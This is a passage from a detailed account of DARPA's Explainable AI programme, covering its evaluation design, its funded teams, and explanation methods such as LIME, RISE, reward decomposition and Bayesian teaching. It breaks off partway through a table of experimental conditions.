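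The operator then has to decide which missions to give the drone next. DARPA pointed out that real conditions often differ from those a system was designed for, and that people will want to use it for unforeseen missions. If the next flight is over mountains in winter, one good decision in a river valley is weak evidence of how the drone will perform. The operator needs to know how the policy generally handles wind and battery life, and whether its training included anything like the mountains. The analyst can use a local explanation of one clip straight away, but the operator needs a global explanation to predict how the drone will behave on future flights.

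### How DARPA planned to test the systems

The call describes the general sequence for the official evaluations in seven steps:

1. The developers receive a problem, which includes training data or a simulator and a description of the tasks that users might face in the final test.
2. They train an explainable model for those tasks. The evaluator may record how many hours of human work this takes.
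3. They combine the model with their explanation interface.
4. A user carries out a related task while the system provides decisions and explains them.
5. The decisions and explanations help or hinder the user's work.
6. The evaluator measures how accurate the model is and how well the explanations help the user understand and manage the system.
7. The evaluator takes the same kinds of measurement for existing machine-learning techniques with a basic interface, as a baseline.

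Measuring both accuracy and explanation against a baseline could have replaced some of the chart's notional positions with real ones. But a baseline comparison is harder to interpret when it measures users' performance. If analysts sort 80 per cent of clips correctly with the new system and 70 per cent with the old one, the improvement might come from the explanations, a more accurate model or a clearer screen. To find out, the evaluator would have to let people use the new system with its explanations switched off. Gunning and Aha included that condition in the plan they described in 2019.

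DARPA envisaged three levels of testing, since studies with people are slow and expensive. Developers could run automated checks as often as they liked. Perhaps once a month, they could collect opinions through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Once a year, they would run more intensive studies of people performing complex tasks. Using Mechanical Turk fits poorly with the idea of the user as a subject expert, because most workers there are not intelligence analysts. Gunning's notes for the slides refer to "surrogate users".

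The slides propose five measures of whether an explanation works. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Measure | What DARPA proposed to assess | Example with the drone |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | The user's ratings of how clear and useful the explanation is | The operator rates the after-action review as clear |
| Mental model | Whether the user understands single decisions and the whole model, knows its strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what it will do and how to intervene | She predicts that the drone will turn back in a strong headwind |
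| Task performance | Whether the explanation improves the user's decisions, with artificial tasks to diagnose understanding | She assigns missions that the drone completes |
| Trust assessment | Whether the user trusts and uses the system appropriately in future | She keeps it away from the mountains if it would fail there |
| Correctability ("extra credit") | Whether the user can identify and correct errors, and continue the training | She gets it to allow for cold batteries |

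User satisfaction is the easiest to measure, but it is the weakest evidence that an explanation works, because people can be pleased with an explanation that misleads them. Task performance and appropriate trust are much closer to the programme's goal.

None of DARPA's five measures directly tests faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation accurately describes how the model reached its decision. The mental-model tests come closest, because someone who relies on a false explanation will often predict the model's behaviour wrongly. But a false explanation can still pass if it leads to correct predictions in the cases tested. DARPA told bidders that an explanation did not have to persuade the user that it was correct, and only had to provide "an understandable rationale for the machine's decision".

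### Schedule, money and exclusions

The programme was to start around 1 May 2017 and last four years, in two phases. In the first phase, lasting 18 months, developers would demonstrate their systems on problems of their own choosing. In the second, lasting 30 months, they would use common problems that the government's evaluator defined after working with them. DARPA planned three rounds of evaluation, one towards the end of the first phase and two in the second.

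The psychology team's draft summary of the theories was due after six months, when the developers were due to give their first demonstrations. The final version was due after twelve months, and the computational model after two years. Developers would therefore have to design their first interfaces before they had much of the psychology meant to guide them.

The call left the amount of funding open, but DARPA's slides give rough figures. The agency expected about eight to twelve development teams, each costing between $800,000 and $2 million a year, and one psychology team. The development teams would therefore cost between $6.4 million and $24 million a year, or about $26 million to $96 million over four years, excluding the psychology team and the evaluator.

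The programme would give DARPA a library of software modules for machine learning and for explanation interfaces. DARPA promised on its web page that people could develop these further for military or commercial use after the programme ended. It strongly encouraged teams to make their software open source and wanted the parts to work together, so that a later developer could replace one team's component with another's. But it told bidders it was not looking for a team to combine all the systems into one.

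The agency also excluded a good deal of research:

- Work that would mainly bring gradual improvements to existing practice was out, as DARPA wanted "revolutionary advances".
- It would fund research on how explanations create trust, but not on trust between people and machines in general.
- Interactive machine learning, visual analytics and the modelling of users' beliefs counted only where they directly helped to explain a model to an end user.
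- The whole programme was unclassified, so teams could not use secret data even in the second phase.

DARPA accepted some human help during training but discouraged teams from relying on large amounts of knowledge entered by hand. That ruled out anything close to Swartout's approach, in which someone first had to set out the medical facts and principles behind a program.

DARPA preferred test problems that used multimedia data and simulated drones, but it also allowed text or speech, self-driving cars and problems unrelated to defence. Computing time would not count in the evaluation, which made it easier to try ambitious methods. However, an explanation that takes too long is useless to someone who has only a minute to decide.

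### What DARPA funded

The programme began in May 2017 with 11 development teams, near the top of the expected range. Universities led seven of the teams, and companies or research institutes led the other four.

| Area | Lead organisations | Some of their test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Both | University of California, Berkeley; Charles River Analytics; University of California, Los Angeles | Driving simulators, the strategy game StarCraft II, questions about images, detecting pedestrians |
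| Autonomy only | Oregon State University; Palo Alto Research Center (PARC); Carnegie Mellon University | Strategy games, simulated drone flights, mobile service robots |
| Data analytics only | SRI International; Raytheon BBN; University of Texas at Dallas; Texas A&M University; Rutgers University | Questions about images and films, activities in cooking videos, posts on social media |

The psychology team came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), with researchers from MacroCognition and Michigan Technological University. The Naval Research Laboratory became the independent evaluator, a role DARPA had not invited proposals for.

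Most of the effort went into neural networks. DARPA's November 2017 update lists six of the 11 teams under deep explanation. The three strategies overlapped, however. Charles River Analytics, for example, appears under deep explanation, but its entry describes its method as model induction, because the team experimented on a trained network to build a separate causal model of it.

The plan for the second phase had changed by the time Gunning and Aha described the programme in 2019. The original schedule called this phase "Comparative Evaluations" and had every team work on common problems. The 2019 version calls it "Government Evaluations", has the developers and the evaluator select the problems, and no longer mentions common ones. The change affects what the programme could find out, because if one team explains a strategy game and another explains cooking videos, their scores do not show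 which technique best combines accuracy and explanation. Replacing the notional chart with a measured one would require testing several techniques on the same problem.

The other change was in the psychology work, where the schedule now refers to a "theoretical" model of explanation instead of the "computational" one it had promised. A theoretical model can help people design explanations and choose measures, as the IHMC team's did, but developers can't run it to predict how well an explanation will work. They would still have to test their explanations on people.

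DARPA's public ambitions grew over time. A later version of its web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, lists XAI among a handful of programmes that the agency expected to lead to "third-wave AI systems", which would understand their surroundings and gradually build explanatory models of the real world. The 2016 call required teams to explain models to users, but set no milestone for building such systems.

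Most of the test problems were further from military work than the examples of the analyst and the operator. PARC's team is the only one in Gunning and Aha's list with a drone simulator. It planned to have drone operators and analysts evaluate its system, so its work came closest to those examples. Games and public image collections were unclassified and easy to share, and researchers could repeat the same situation as often as necessary. But results from them still need checking before anyone relies on them in intelligence work, where a mistake does more harm and the user knows far more about the subject.

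### What the design left out

By November 2017, DARPA was saying that medicine, finance and law needed explainable AI, as the military did. But the two test areas stayed the same, and none of the test problems that Gunning and Aha list comes from those three fields. This omission matters because people in these fields often make decisions about someone else.

DARPA designed its programme for the person using the system, which was reasonable for a military research agency whose users were analysts and operators. This choice limits how far the results apply to cases like that of Eric Loomis, where the end user of the COMPAS score was the judge. Better explanations might have helped the judge decide how much weight to give the score. But Loomis, as the person being scored, needed something he could use to dispute it, and DARPA's plan had no measure of whether explanations provided that.

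The call also did not address secrecy. It treated opacity as a result of complexity, and DARPA could require its own contractors to hand over their source code. A company that sells a secret risk score does not have to give its code to the people it scores. Model induction might help because it needs only a model's inputs and outputs, but someone must first let an outsider run the model many times.

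The plan also did not compare explanations with other ways of achieving the same goal, since the baseline was an existing model with a basic interface. Another group of operators could have received a table showing how often the drone had failed in wind, in cold weather and over mountains. If this group had chosen missions as well as the operators with explanations, the result would have supported London's view that people need good test results more than explanations. If the operators with explanations had done better on missions the table did not cover, the result would have supported DARPA's view.

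The refused loan applicant would be no better off than Loomis. She too might ask "Why did you do that?", but under DARPA's plan the loan officer gets the answer. Even correctability, the extra-credit measure, is about the user correcting the system. A bank's model could score well on all five measures, with a loan officer who understands it and relies on it sensibly, while the applicant learns only that she was refused.

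## The explanation methods the DARPA teams developed, 2017–2021

The table summarises the approaches of DARPA's 11 development teams, as Gunning and Aha described them in 2019.

| Lead organisation | Approach | Area |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Neural networks that produce explanations, with a model of the user's beliefs to select the useful ones | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | Experiments on a trained network, which yield a causal model and a narrative for the user | Both |
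| University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | Models with a readable structure of parts and alternatives | Both |
| Oregon State University | Agents written as programs, with some choices left to learning | Autonomy |
| Palo Alto Research Center | A cognitive model that connects a drone's neural networks to terms people use | Autonomy |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Readable reinforcement-learning policies, and ways to explain opaque ones | Autonomy |
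| SRI International | Written justifications shown with the visual evidence | Data analytics |
| Raytheon BBN | Networks whose single units carry names, with answers laid out as arguments | Data analytics |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees | Data analytics |
| Texas A&M University | "Mimic learning", in which a simple model copies a deep one | Data analytics |
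| Rutgers University | Training examples selected to teach the user | Data analytics |

*Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), a review from outside the programme, describes the teams' work as mostly local, post hoc explanations of deep networks. Such explanations suit DARPA's analyst better than its drone operator.

### LIME: a simple formula for one case

DARPA's call cited LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), a method from outside the programme, as an example of model induction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Even when a model is too complicated for any short formula to imitate everywhere, a weighted sum may imitate it quite well for inputs close to one particular case.

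To explain how a model classified a message, LIME goes through these steps:

1. It lists the words in the message. The model itself may use something much less readable, but the explanation will be about words.
2. It makes altered copies of the message by deleting words at random.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
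5. It fits a weighted sum of a few words to the recorded outputs, taking most account of the copies with high weights.

For an image, it uses patches of similar pixels instead of words and greys some of them out. In symbols, the explanation of a case *x* is

*ξ*(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*ₓ) + Ω(*g*)].

Here *f* is the opaque model and *g* is a candidate from *G*, a family of simple models. *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*, Ω(*g*) measures how complicated *g* is, and "argmin" means the candidate with the lowest total. For weighted sums, Ribeiro and colleagues use

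*L* = Σ *π*ₓ(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²,

where *z* is an altered copy, *z*′ records which words it still contains, and *π*ₓ(*z*) is its weight. They set Ω to infinity for any formula with more than *K* words, which simply limits the length of the explanation.

In one example, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94 per cent of test messages right. LIME's explanation for one message gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

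With invented figures, suppose a message contains "Posting" and "Host", and the classifier gives it a 0.90 probability of being about atheism. With only two words, there are four possible versions:

| Words kept | Model's output | Weight | Output of LIME's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 |
| "Posting" only | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| "Host" only | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Neither | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

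The formula with the smallest weighted error is 0.20 + 0.54 for "Posting" + 0.14 for "Host". The user would see that "Posting" counts for nearly four times as much as "Host", which is a good reason to distrust the classifier despite its test score.

The example also shows that a weighted sum leaves out how one word's effect depends on the others. Deleting "Host" from the full message lowers the model's output by 0.20, but deleting it after "Posting" has been removed lowers the output by only 0.02. The formula gives 0.14 both times. If a model depends heavily on such combinations even for inputs close to the one being explained, no weighted sum will describe it faithfully. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest telling the user how well the formula fits the altered copies.

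*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), which introduced LIME, notes that the features used in an explanation may be unable to describe what the model relies on. A model that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone cannot be explained by listing patches of the image, because the tone covers all of it. LIME also generates altered copies of its input at random, so two runs on the same message may give somewhat different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty, which a list of words does not show.

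LIME is slow for images. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction on a laptop took under three seconds for a large random forest but about ten minutes for an image network. To give users a view of the whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed explaining a set of representative cases. The user then has to work out the general pattern from those cases, and could miss a fault that none of them involves.

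### RISE: hiding random parts of an image

The patches that LIME uses for images may not match the regions that mattered to the network. Boston University researchers on Berkeley's team avoided patches in *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). They covered the image with many random masks, ran the network on each masked image, and recorded which pixels tended to be visible when the score was high.

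The importance of a pixel *λ* is

*S*(*λ*) = *E*[*f*(*I* ⊙ *M*) | *M*(*λ*) = 1].

*I* is the image, *M* is a random mask with 1 for each visible pixel and 0 for each hidden one, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. *S*(*λ*) is therefore the network's average score over all the masks that leave *λ* visible. Nobody can try every mask, so RISE estimates the average from *N* random ones:

*S*(*λ*) ≈ Σ *f*(*I* ⊙ *M*ᵢ) · *M*ᵢ(*λ*) / (*N* · *E*[*M*]),

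where *E*[*M*] is the average share of the masks that leaves a given pixel visible.

Suppose four masks each leave half of a photograph of sheep visible, and the network's scores for "cow" are 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. A pixel on a black sheep is visible under the first two masks, so its importance is (0.6 + 0.5) / (4 × 0.5) = 0.55. A pixel in the grass is visible under the first and third, so its importance is (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35. This is also the average of all four scores, so the grass made no difference to the result. An irrelevant pixel therefore does not score zero, and only comparisons between pixels in the same map are informative.

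RISE draws each mask on a coarse grid, enlarges it so that the edges blur, and shifts it by a random amount. If it instead hid or showed each pixel independently of its neighbours, there would be far too many possible masks, and the speckled images might distort the network's output.

The sheep come from a real example in which ResNet50, a widely used network, detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep. RISE traced the label to the black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep, but RISE can't confirm this because it uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Its map shows only where the evidence was, so the user can't tell from it whether the network responded to the animal's colour, its outline or both.

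RISE is still used as a standard method. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanations for systems that detect objects in images, recommends it for any vision model because it needs no access to the model's internals. The review also describes the maps as free of noise, which is too generous for estimates based on random samples, and says that they agree better with human explanations. That agreement is not necessarily an advantage, because a network may recognise cows by the grass around them, and a correct map would then mark the grass. Petsiuk and colleagues gave this example when they argued for testing maps against the network instead of against people's opinions.

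### Experiments on concepts inside a network

Charles River Analytics wanted explanations that used concepts people could name, such as a head or the outline of a body. In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018), Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg looked for such concepts inside a neural network and then tested whether its output depended on them.

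Harradon and colleagues first inserted three or four small extra networks, called autoencoders, between the layers of the trained network. An autoencoder compresses its input into a simpler form and then reconstructs the original. They trained the autoencoders to produce a small set of smooth, mostly empty images, and treated each image as a concept. They also trained them so that the rest of the network would reach the same classification from the reconstruction as from the original.

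They then ran many pictures through the network. Each time, they blanked out every concept image with a probability of 0.1 and recorded what happened to the later concepts and to the final output. From these records they built a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities in which each layer of concepts depends on the one before. The effect of a concept *c* on, say, the detection of a pedestrian is

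*P*(pedestrian | do(*c* = *v*)) − *P*(pedestrian).

The "do" means that someone sets *c* to the value *v*, rather than only observing that value. In the pneumonia records, for example, patients with asthma died less often, but giving someone asthma would not protect them. Harradon and colleagues average the effect over the values *c* can take.

In a network that detects pedestrians, one concept seemed to correspond to a person's outline and had an average effect of 0.097. Another seemed to correspond to feet and had an effect of only 0.0007, so whether a person's feet are visible may make little difference to this network's output. The concept with the largest effect, 0.175, appears in the results only under a code number. The method finds concepts without anyone naming them, so a person has to look at several pictures that produce similar concept images and decide what they have in common.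 The person may misidentify the concept even if the measured effect is right.

The causal diagram is also much simpler than the network. It reduces each concept image to an average, and then to "high" or "low", so it can't explain a decision that depended on where the outline was in the picture.

The team next tried to explain the behaviour of game-playing agents. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that learned the Atari game Amidar, in which a player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent played about as well as a person and seemed to dodge enemies at the last moment. The researchers wanted explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would have carried on if the enemy had not been there", but whatever they tried, the explanations made no sense.

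They eventually suspected that the agent itself was at fault. When they removed enemies, moved the player or marked parts of the board as already visited, its score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had no general rule about enemies. Druce and colleagues call its actions fundamentally unexplainable, and compare the agent to an actor who leaves the stage because the script says so. The failed explanations were still useful, because they led the team to a fault that was not visible in the game score.

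Varied training helped in another game, CoinRun, where agents trained on 10,000 versions of the environment coped with 80 or 90 per cent of new versions, depending on the learning algorithm.

Even with a sound agent and an accurate causal model, deciding what to tell the user is hard. Many different changes would have altered a decision, some large changes to one factor and others small changes to several. Druce and colleagues give the example of flowers that died because nobody watered them. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but people mention only the gardener. In 2021 they still regarded ranking such alternatives automatically as an open research problem.

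### Network dissection: names for single units

Network dissection starts with a list of named concepts and searches a network for units that match them. A unit is one of the many small detectors in a layer, and it gives a high or low value for each part of an image. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared each unit's responses to a large collection of images with each of the images' labels for objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours.

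The comparison measures overlap. For a unit and a concept, it adds up two areas over all the images:

score = (area where the unit responds strongly *and* the concept is present) / (area where *either* is true).

If a unit responds strongly to 1,000 pixels, wheels cover 1,200 pixels, and 800 pixels are in both, the score is 800 / 1,400, or about 0.57. The unit is named after a concept it matches well, here "wheel". Units that match nothing on the list stay unnamed.

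A network could store information in mixtures of units, with no single unit meaning much on its own. To test this, Bau and colleagues compared single units with random mixtures of them. The extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), which DARPA's programme helped to fund, reports that single units were significantly easier to interpret than the mixtures.

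Raytheon BBN's team, which included researchers from MIT, wanted to turn named units into sentences explaining a network's answers. In Gunning and Aha's example, the explanation is that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. But a unit's name describes only what it responds to. A "wheel" unit may respond strongly to the picture while the network's answer depends on the cyclist. Testing this requires switching the unit off and seeing whether the answer changes, much as Charles River Analytics did with its concepts.

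The other limitation is that dissection can only name concepts on its list. If an X-ray network had a unit that detected the metal tokens Zech and colleagues describe, dissection would name it correctly only if somebody had thought to include metal tokens.

### Bayesian teaching: examples selected for the learner

Another way to explain a decision is to show the user similar cases from the training data. Carnegie Mellon's team worked on finding the training cases that had most influenced an agent. Rutgers selected cases by their likely effect on the person looking at them. The two methods can select different cases, because a case that strongly influenced the model may tell a person very little.

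The selection rule comes from the theory of teaching. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) states it in terms of a teacher *T*, which is the explanation program, and a learner *L*, which is a mathematical model of the user:

*P*_T(*x* | *Θ*) ∝ *P*_L(*Θ* | *x*).

*Θ* is what the user should understand, such as the label that an AI system gives to an X-ray, and *x* is a possible set of examples. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The more likely a set is to lead the learner to *Θ*, the more likely the program is to select it.

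The July 2021 slides by Turek show the method applied to collapsed lungs, in a project between Rutgers and GE Healthcare. A doctor sees the X-ray next to training images that the system associates with a collapsed lung and with a healthy one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program has three sets of images to choose from, and that the learner model would reach the system's answer with a probability of 0.9 after the first set, 0.6 after the second and 0.3 after the third. The program divides each probability by their sum, 1.8, so it selects the first set with a probability of 0.5, the second with 0.33 and the third with 0.17.

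People often assume that an unfamiliar system reasons as they do. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) presents Bayesian Teaching as a way to correct this assumption. It applies the method to ResNet-50, modifying the network to supply the probabilities the method needs. It also adds saliency maps, which break the examples into smaller parts.

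Turek says in his slides that the selected examples "optimally teach" the user, which is true only if the user learns the way the learner model does. An experienced radiologist and a medical student may learn different things from the same images, and a set selected for one might mislead the other.

The rule also doesn't depend on whether the system's answer is correct. *Θ* is whatever the system concluded, so if it wrongly diagnoses a collapsed lung, good teaching helps the doctor see why it reached that diagnosis, but she has to notice for herself that the lung is fine.

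Examples also leave the user to guess which feature they share. If every "collapsed" example shows a chest tube, a doctor may well look at the lungs and conclude that the network uses them too, when it may be detecting the tube, as Zech and colleagues warned. Adding an accurate saliency map might help.

### Reward decomposition: why an agent preferred one action

An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually chooses actions by comparing *Q*-values. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and follows its policy afterwards. If a drone's *Q*-value is 2 for turning back and −3 for flying on, it turns back. The operator can't tell why from these numbers, because each one combines all the expected rewards and penalties into a single total.

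Reward decomposition keeps the reasons apart. Before training, the designer splits the reward *R* into types that people can understand, so that

*R*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *R*_c(*s*, *a*) and therefore *Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*_c(*s*, *a*),

where *c* stands for one type of reward. The agent learns a separate *Q*_c for each type but still chooses the action with the highest total. According to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), van Seijen and colleagues proposed this structure in 2017 to make learning more efficient. Juozapaitis and colleagues, from the Oregon State team, suggested in 2019 that it could explain an agent's decisions.

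Here is the drone in the river valley again, with invented values for four types of reward:

| | Area searched | Battery | Wind damage | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn back | +12 | −5 | −3 | −2 | +2 |
| Fly on | +30 | −20 | −9 | −4 | −3 |
| Difference | −18 | +15 | +6 | +2 | +5 |

The last row is what Oregon State's researchers call a reward difference explanation. Turning back loses 18 points because it means searching less ground. It gains 15 points on the risk of running out of battery, 6 on wind damage and 2 on time, a total of 23, so turning back scores 5 points higher overall.

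A full list of a dozen types of reward would be tiring to read. A "minimal sufficient explanation" gives only enough advantages to outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the battery contributes 15, which is not enough to outweigh the disadvantages, which total 18, but the battery and wind damage together come to 21. The operator would read that the drone turned back because of the battery and the wind, although it would search less ground.

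The agent used these numbers to choose its action, whereas LIME relies on a surrogate model that imitates the original. But each *Q*_c usually comes from a neural network, and the table doesn't explain why the predicted loss on the battery was 20 points. That prediction may rest on a wrong estimate of the headwind. The operator can see what the drone was trying to avoid but can't tell from the table whether the prediction was accurate.

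Someone also has to split the reward before training, so the method can't be used for an agent that has already been trained or for a game with a single final score. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that users need further steps before they can act on such explanations. An operator who wants the drone to search more ground can see that it gives too much weight to its battery, but not how to change that.

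Reward decomposition is still in use. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several projects that combine it with other explanations. Among the projects in the survey that explain what an agent expects to happen, 16 describe future situations and 10 describe future rewards, often by decomposing the rewards. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) includes reward decomposition among the current methods for agents that control wireless networks.

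Newer research fills some of the gaps. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) gives a language model access to the decomposed values so that it can explain a robot's behaviour in words. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split an agent's expectations by time. For the drone, their method could show that the battery becomes a problem only in the last few minutes of the flight, which a single figure of −20 does not show.

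### And-or graphs: a model with a readable structure

UCLA's team built part of the explanation into the model by using an and-or graph, which describes a scene or an activity in terms of its parts. An "and" node lists parts that belong together. For example, "loading a vehicle" might combine a vehicle, a person and an object the person is carrying. An "or" node lists alternatives, which for "vehicle" might be "truck" and "van".

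The system interprets a video by picking one alternative at every "or" node, based on probabilities. This produces a parse graph, a tree that shows how the system put the scene together. An analyst who asks why the system reported loading can see that it found a truck, a person and a box, and how confident it was of each. UCLA's graphs covered space, time and causes. Gunning and Aha describe two further levels of explanation: what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and why it valued one result over another.

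This comes close to the traces of MYCIN, in which the explanation and the decision came from the same structure. An analyst could correct "box" to "toolbox" without changing the rest of the graph. But neural networks still supply the features at the bottom of the graph, so it cannot explain why the system mistook a shed for a truck. The graph can also describe only activities whose parts it contains, so anything new in the video must either fit an existing node or go unexplained.

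### Guided Zoom: using saliency maps to correct mistakes

One project on Berkeley's team used tools developed for explanation to make a model more accurate. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) dealt with classifying images into very similar categories, such as species of birds. An ordinary network often ranks the correct species second or third. Its first choice was correct for 82.3 per cent of bird images, but its first five choices included the correct species for 95.6 per cent.

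Guided Zoom re-examines those top choices:

1. The ordinary network gives each likely species a probability.
2. For each of these species, a saliency map finds the small patch of the image that supports it most.
3. A second network judges which species the patch shows. Bargal and colleagues trained it on patches from training images that the first network had classified correctly.
4. The program blacks out the patch, finds the next most important one, and repeats this once more.
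5. It adds up the results, with a weight of 0.4 for the original probability and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three patches.

In one of their examples, the first network misclassified a yellow-breasted chat as a yellow-throated vireo. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that it gave the vireo 0.5 and the chat 0.4. The second network then scores the three patches for the vireo 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and those for the chat 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The program's actual weights are 0.4 for the first network's probability and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the patches. The vireo's total is 0.2 + 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.34 and the chat's is 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.59, so the program changes its answer to the chat.

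| Images | Ordinary network | Guided Zoom in Turek's slides | Guided Zoom, main version in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | 82.3% | 85.0% | 85.0–85.4% |
| Dogs (120 breeds) | 86.9% | 88.3% | 88.4–88.5% |
| Aircraft (100 variants) | 87.5% | 88.9% | 89.0–89.1% |

Turek's figures match those for a variant in the paper that combines three kinds of saliency map, including RISE. By these figures, Guided Zoom made 11 to 15 per cent fewer mistakes than the ordinary network. It also improved a stronger network's accuracy on birds, but by less, from 86.5 per cent to 87.6 or 87.7.

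So explanation tools can improve a model, at least on this kind of task, but it is less certain how much of the gain comes from the explanations. Guided Zoom adds a second large network and gives it a close-up view, and both might help somewhat even if the patches were not the ones that mattered to the first network. No person reads the maps in this process, so the gain in accuracy doesn't mean that anyone understands the model better.

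Turek also says in his slides that the method confirms the classifier is "looking in the correct locations". Bargal and colleagues define the right reasons more narrowly, as reasons that resemble those behind correct decisions in training. If a hospital's metal token had helped a network classify thousands of training X-rays correctly, the token would count as good evidence, and Guided Zoom would make the network's mistake harder to correct.

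## How the programme measured explanations and what its user studies found

Before DARPA could tell whether its teams' explanations worked, it needed a definition of what an explanation should do for the person who receives it. The psychology team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), was given that task. Its members included William Clancey, who had tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules decades earlier, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, a page on his website.

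### From explanation to reliance

Gunning and Aha reproduce the team's model as a diagram. In it, an explanation changes the user's mental model of the system, and a better mental model helps the user and the system do their task better together. With experience, the user's initial trust or mistrust gives way to appropriate reliance.

Suppose the drone operator thinks her drone turns back at random, then learns about the headwind from the after-action review. She now expects it to turn back in strong winds, so she plans shorter flights on windy days and completes more missions. Any of these steps can fail. She may misread the review, or understand it but find that it doesn't help with the missions she has to plan.

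*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) treats the links between the steps as hypotheses, for several reasons. In earlier research, people controlled a simulated industrial process well while misunderstanding how it worked. In another study, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behaviour. An explanation can also do harm by overwhelming the user with detail or reinforcing a mistaken idea.

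Trust may also rise and fall while someone uses a system. A user with good reason to trust an image classifier may see it make a mistake that no person would make, and then doubt everything it reports. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend measuring trust several times during an experiment, since a single rating at the end would miss these changes.

The team also drew on research into how people explain things to one another. Hoffman and colleagues count contrastive reasoning among the key concepts and refer readers to a 2017 review by Tim Miller. In contrastive reasoning, people explain why one thing happened instead of another. When the analyst asks why the system chose "loading" over "parking", a good answer cites the man carrying a box towards the truck rather than the mere presence of the truck.

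Everyday explanations are selective in other ways too. When flowers die for lack of water, people blame the gardener and not the Queen of England, though neither watered them. So most users probably don't want a list of every cause, but whoever shortens the list has to guess which causes a particular user would leave out.

### Questionnaires and tests

Hoffman and colleagues proposed ways to measure each step, and added curiosity, because people usually ask for an explanation when something has surprised them.

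| What researchers measure | How they measure it | Sample item or task |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness of the explanation | Experts who did not build the system answer yes or no | Is the explanation sufficiently detailed? |
| Satisfaction | Users rate eight statements from 1 to 5 | "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool |
| Curiosity | Users tick their reasons for asking | "I want to understand what the AI will do next" |
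| Mental model | Users predict the system's behaviour, describe how it works or draw a diagram | Predict how the system will classify a new image, and say why |
| Trust | Users rate eight statements from 1 to 5 | "I am wary of the tool" |
| Performance | Researchers record successes, errors and time | Count the cases a user needs before she reaches a set standard |

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system. But they cite research showing that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and that explaining a system in their own words can correct this.

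The team tried out the satisfaction scale on eight students and junior researchers at IHMC, who rated good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Forecasters use a mathematical model of the atmosphere to predict a hurricane's path, but one of the bad explanations was that computers look up the routes of earlier hurricanes that started in the same place. Someone who knows no meteorology could easily find that explanation clear and complete, and would give it a high score.

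The trust scale has a similar weakness. A user gets a high score for agreeing that she can count on the tool "to be correct all the time", though no tool is always correct. The total measures how much she trusts the system. To learn whether that trust is justified, researchers have to compare the advice she accepts with the advice that turns out to be correct.

Tests of users' mental models measure users' knowledge more directly. One method is to break an expert's explanation into separate claims and count how many appear in the user's own account. Hoffman and colleagues split a short explanation of a car's cruise control into six claims, one of which is that the control unit calculates the car's speed. A user who mentions four of the six scores 67 per cent for completeness. Researchers must count mistakes separately, because a user could mention all six claims and add several false ones.

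None of these measures has a pass mark. Hoffman and colleagues point out that a success rate of about 90 per cent would be ordinary for a surgeon treating carpal tunnel syndrome, a common wrist complaint, but astonishing for a spinal surgeon. Somebody has to decide what is good enough for each use, and the researchers regard that decision as a matter of policy.

### Four versions of each experiment

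Gunning and Aha describe an evaluation plan with four experimental conditions. The scores in the table are invented and represent the share of video clips that analysts sort correctly.

| Condition | System | Explanations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The best existing system that can't explain itself | None | 70% |
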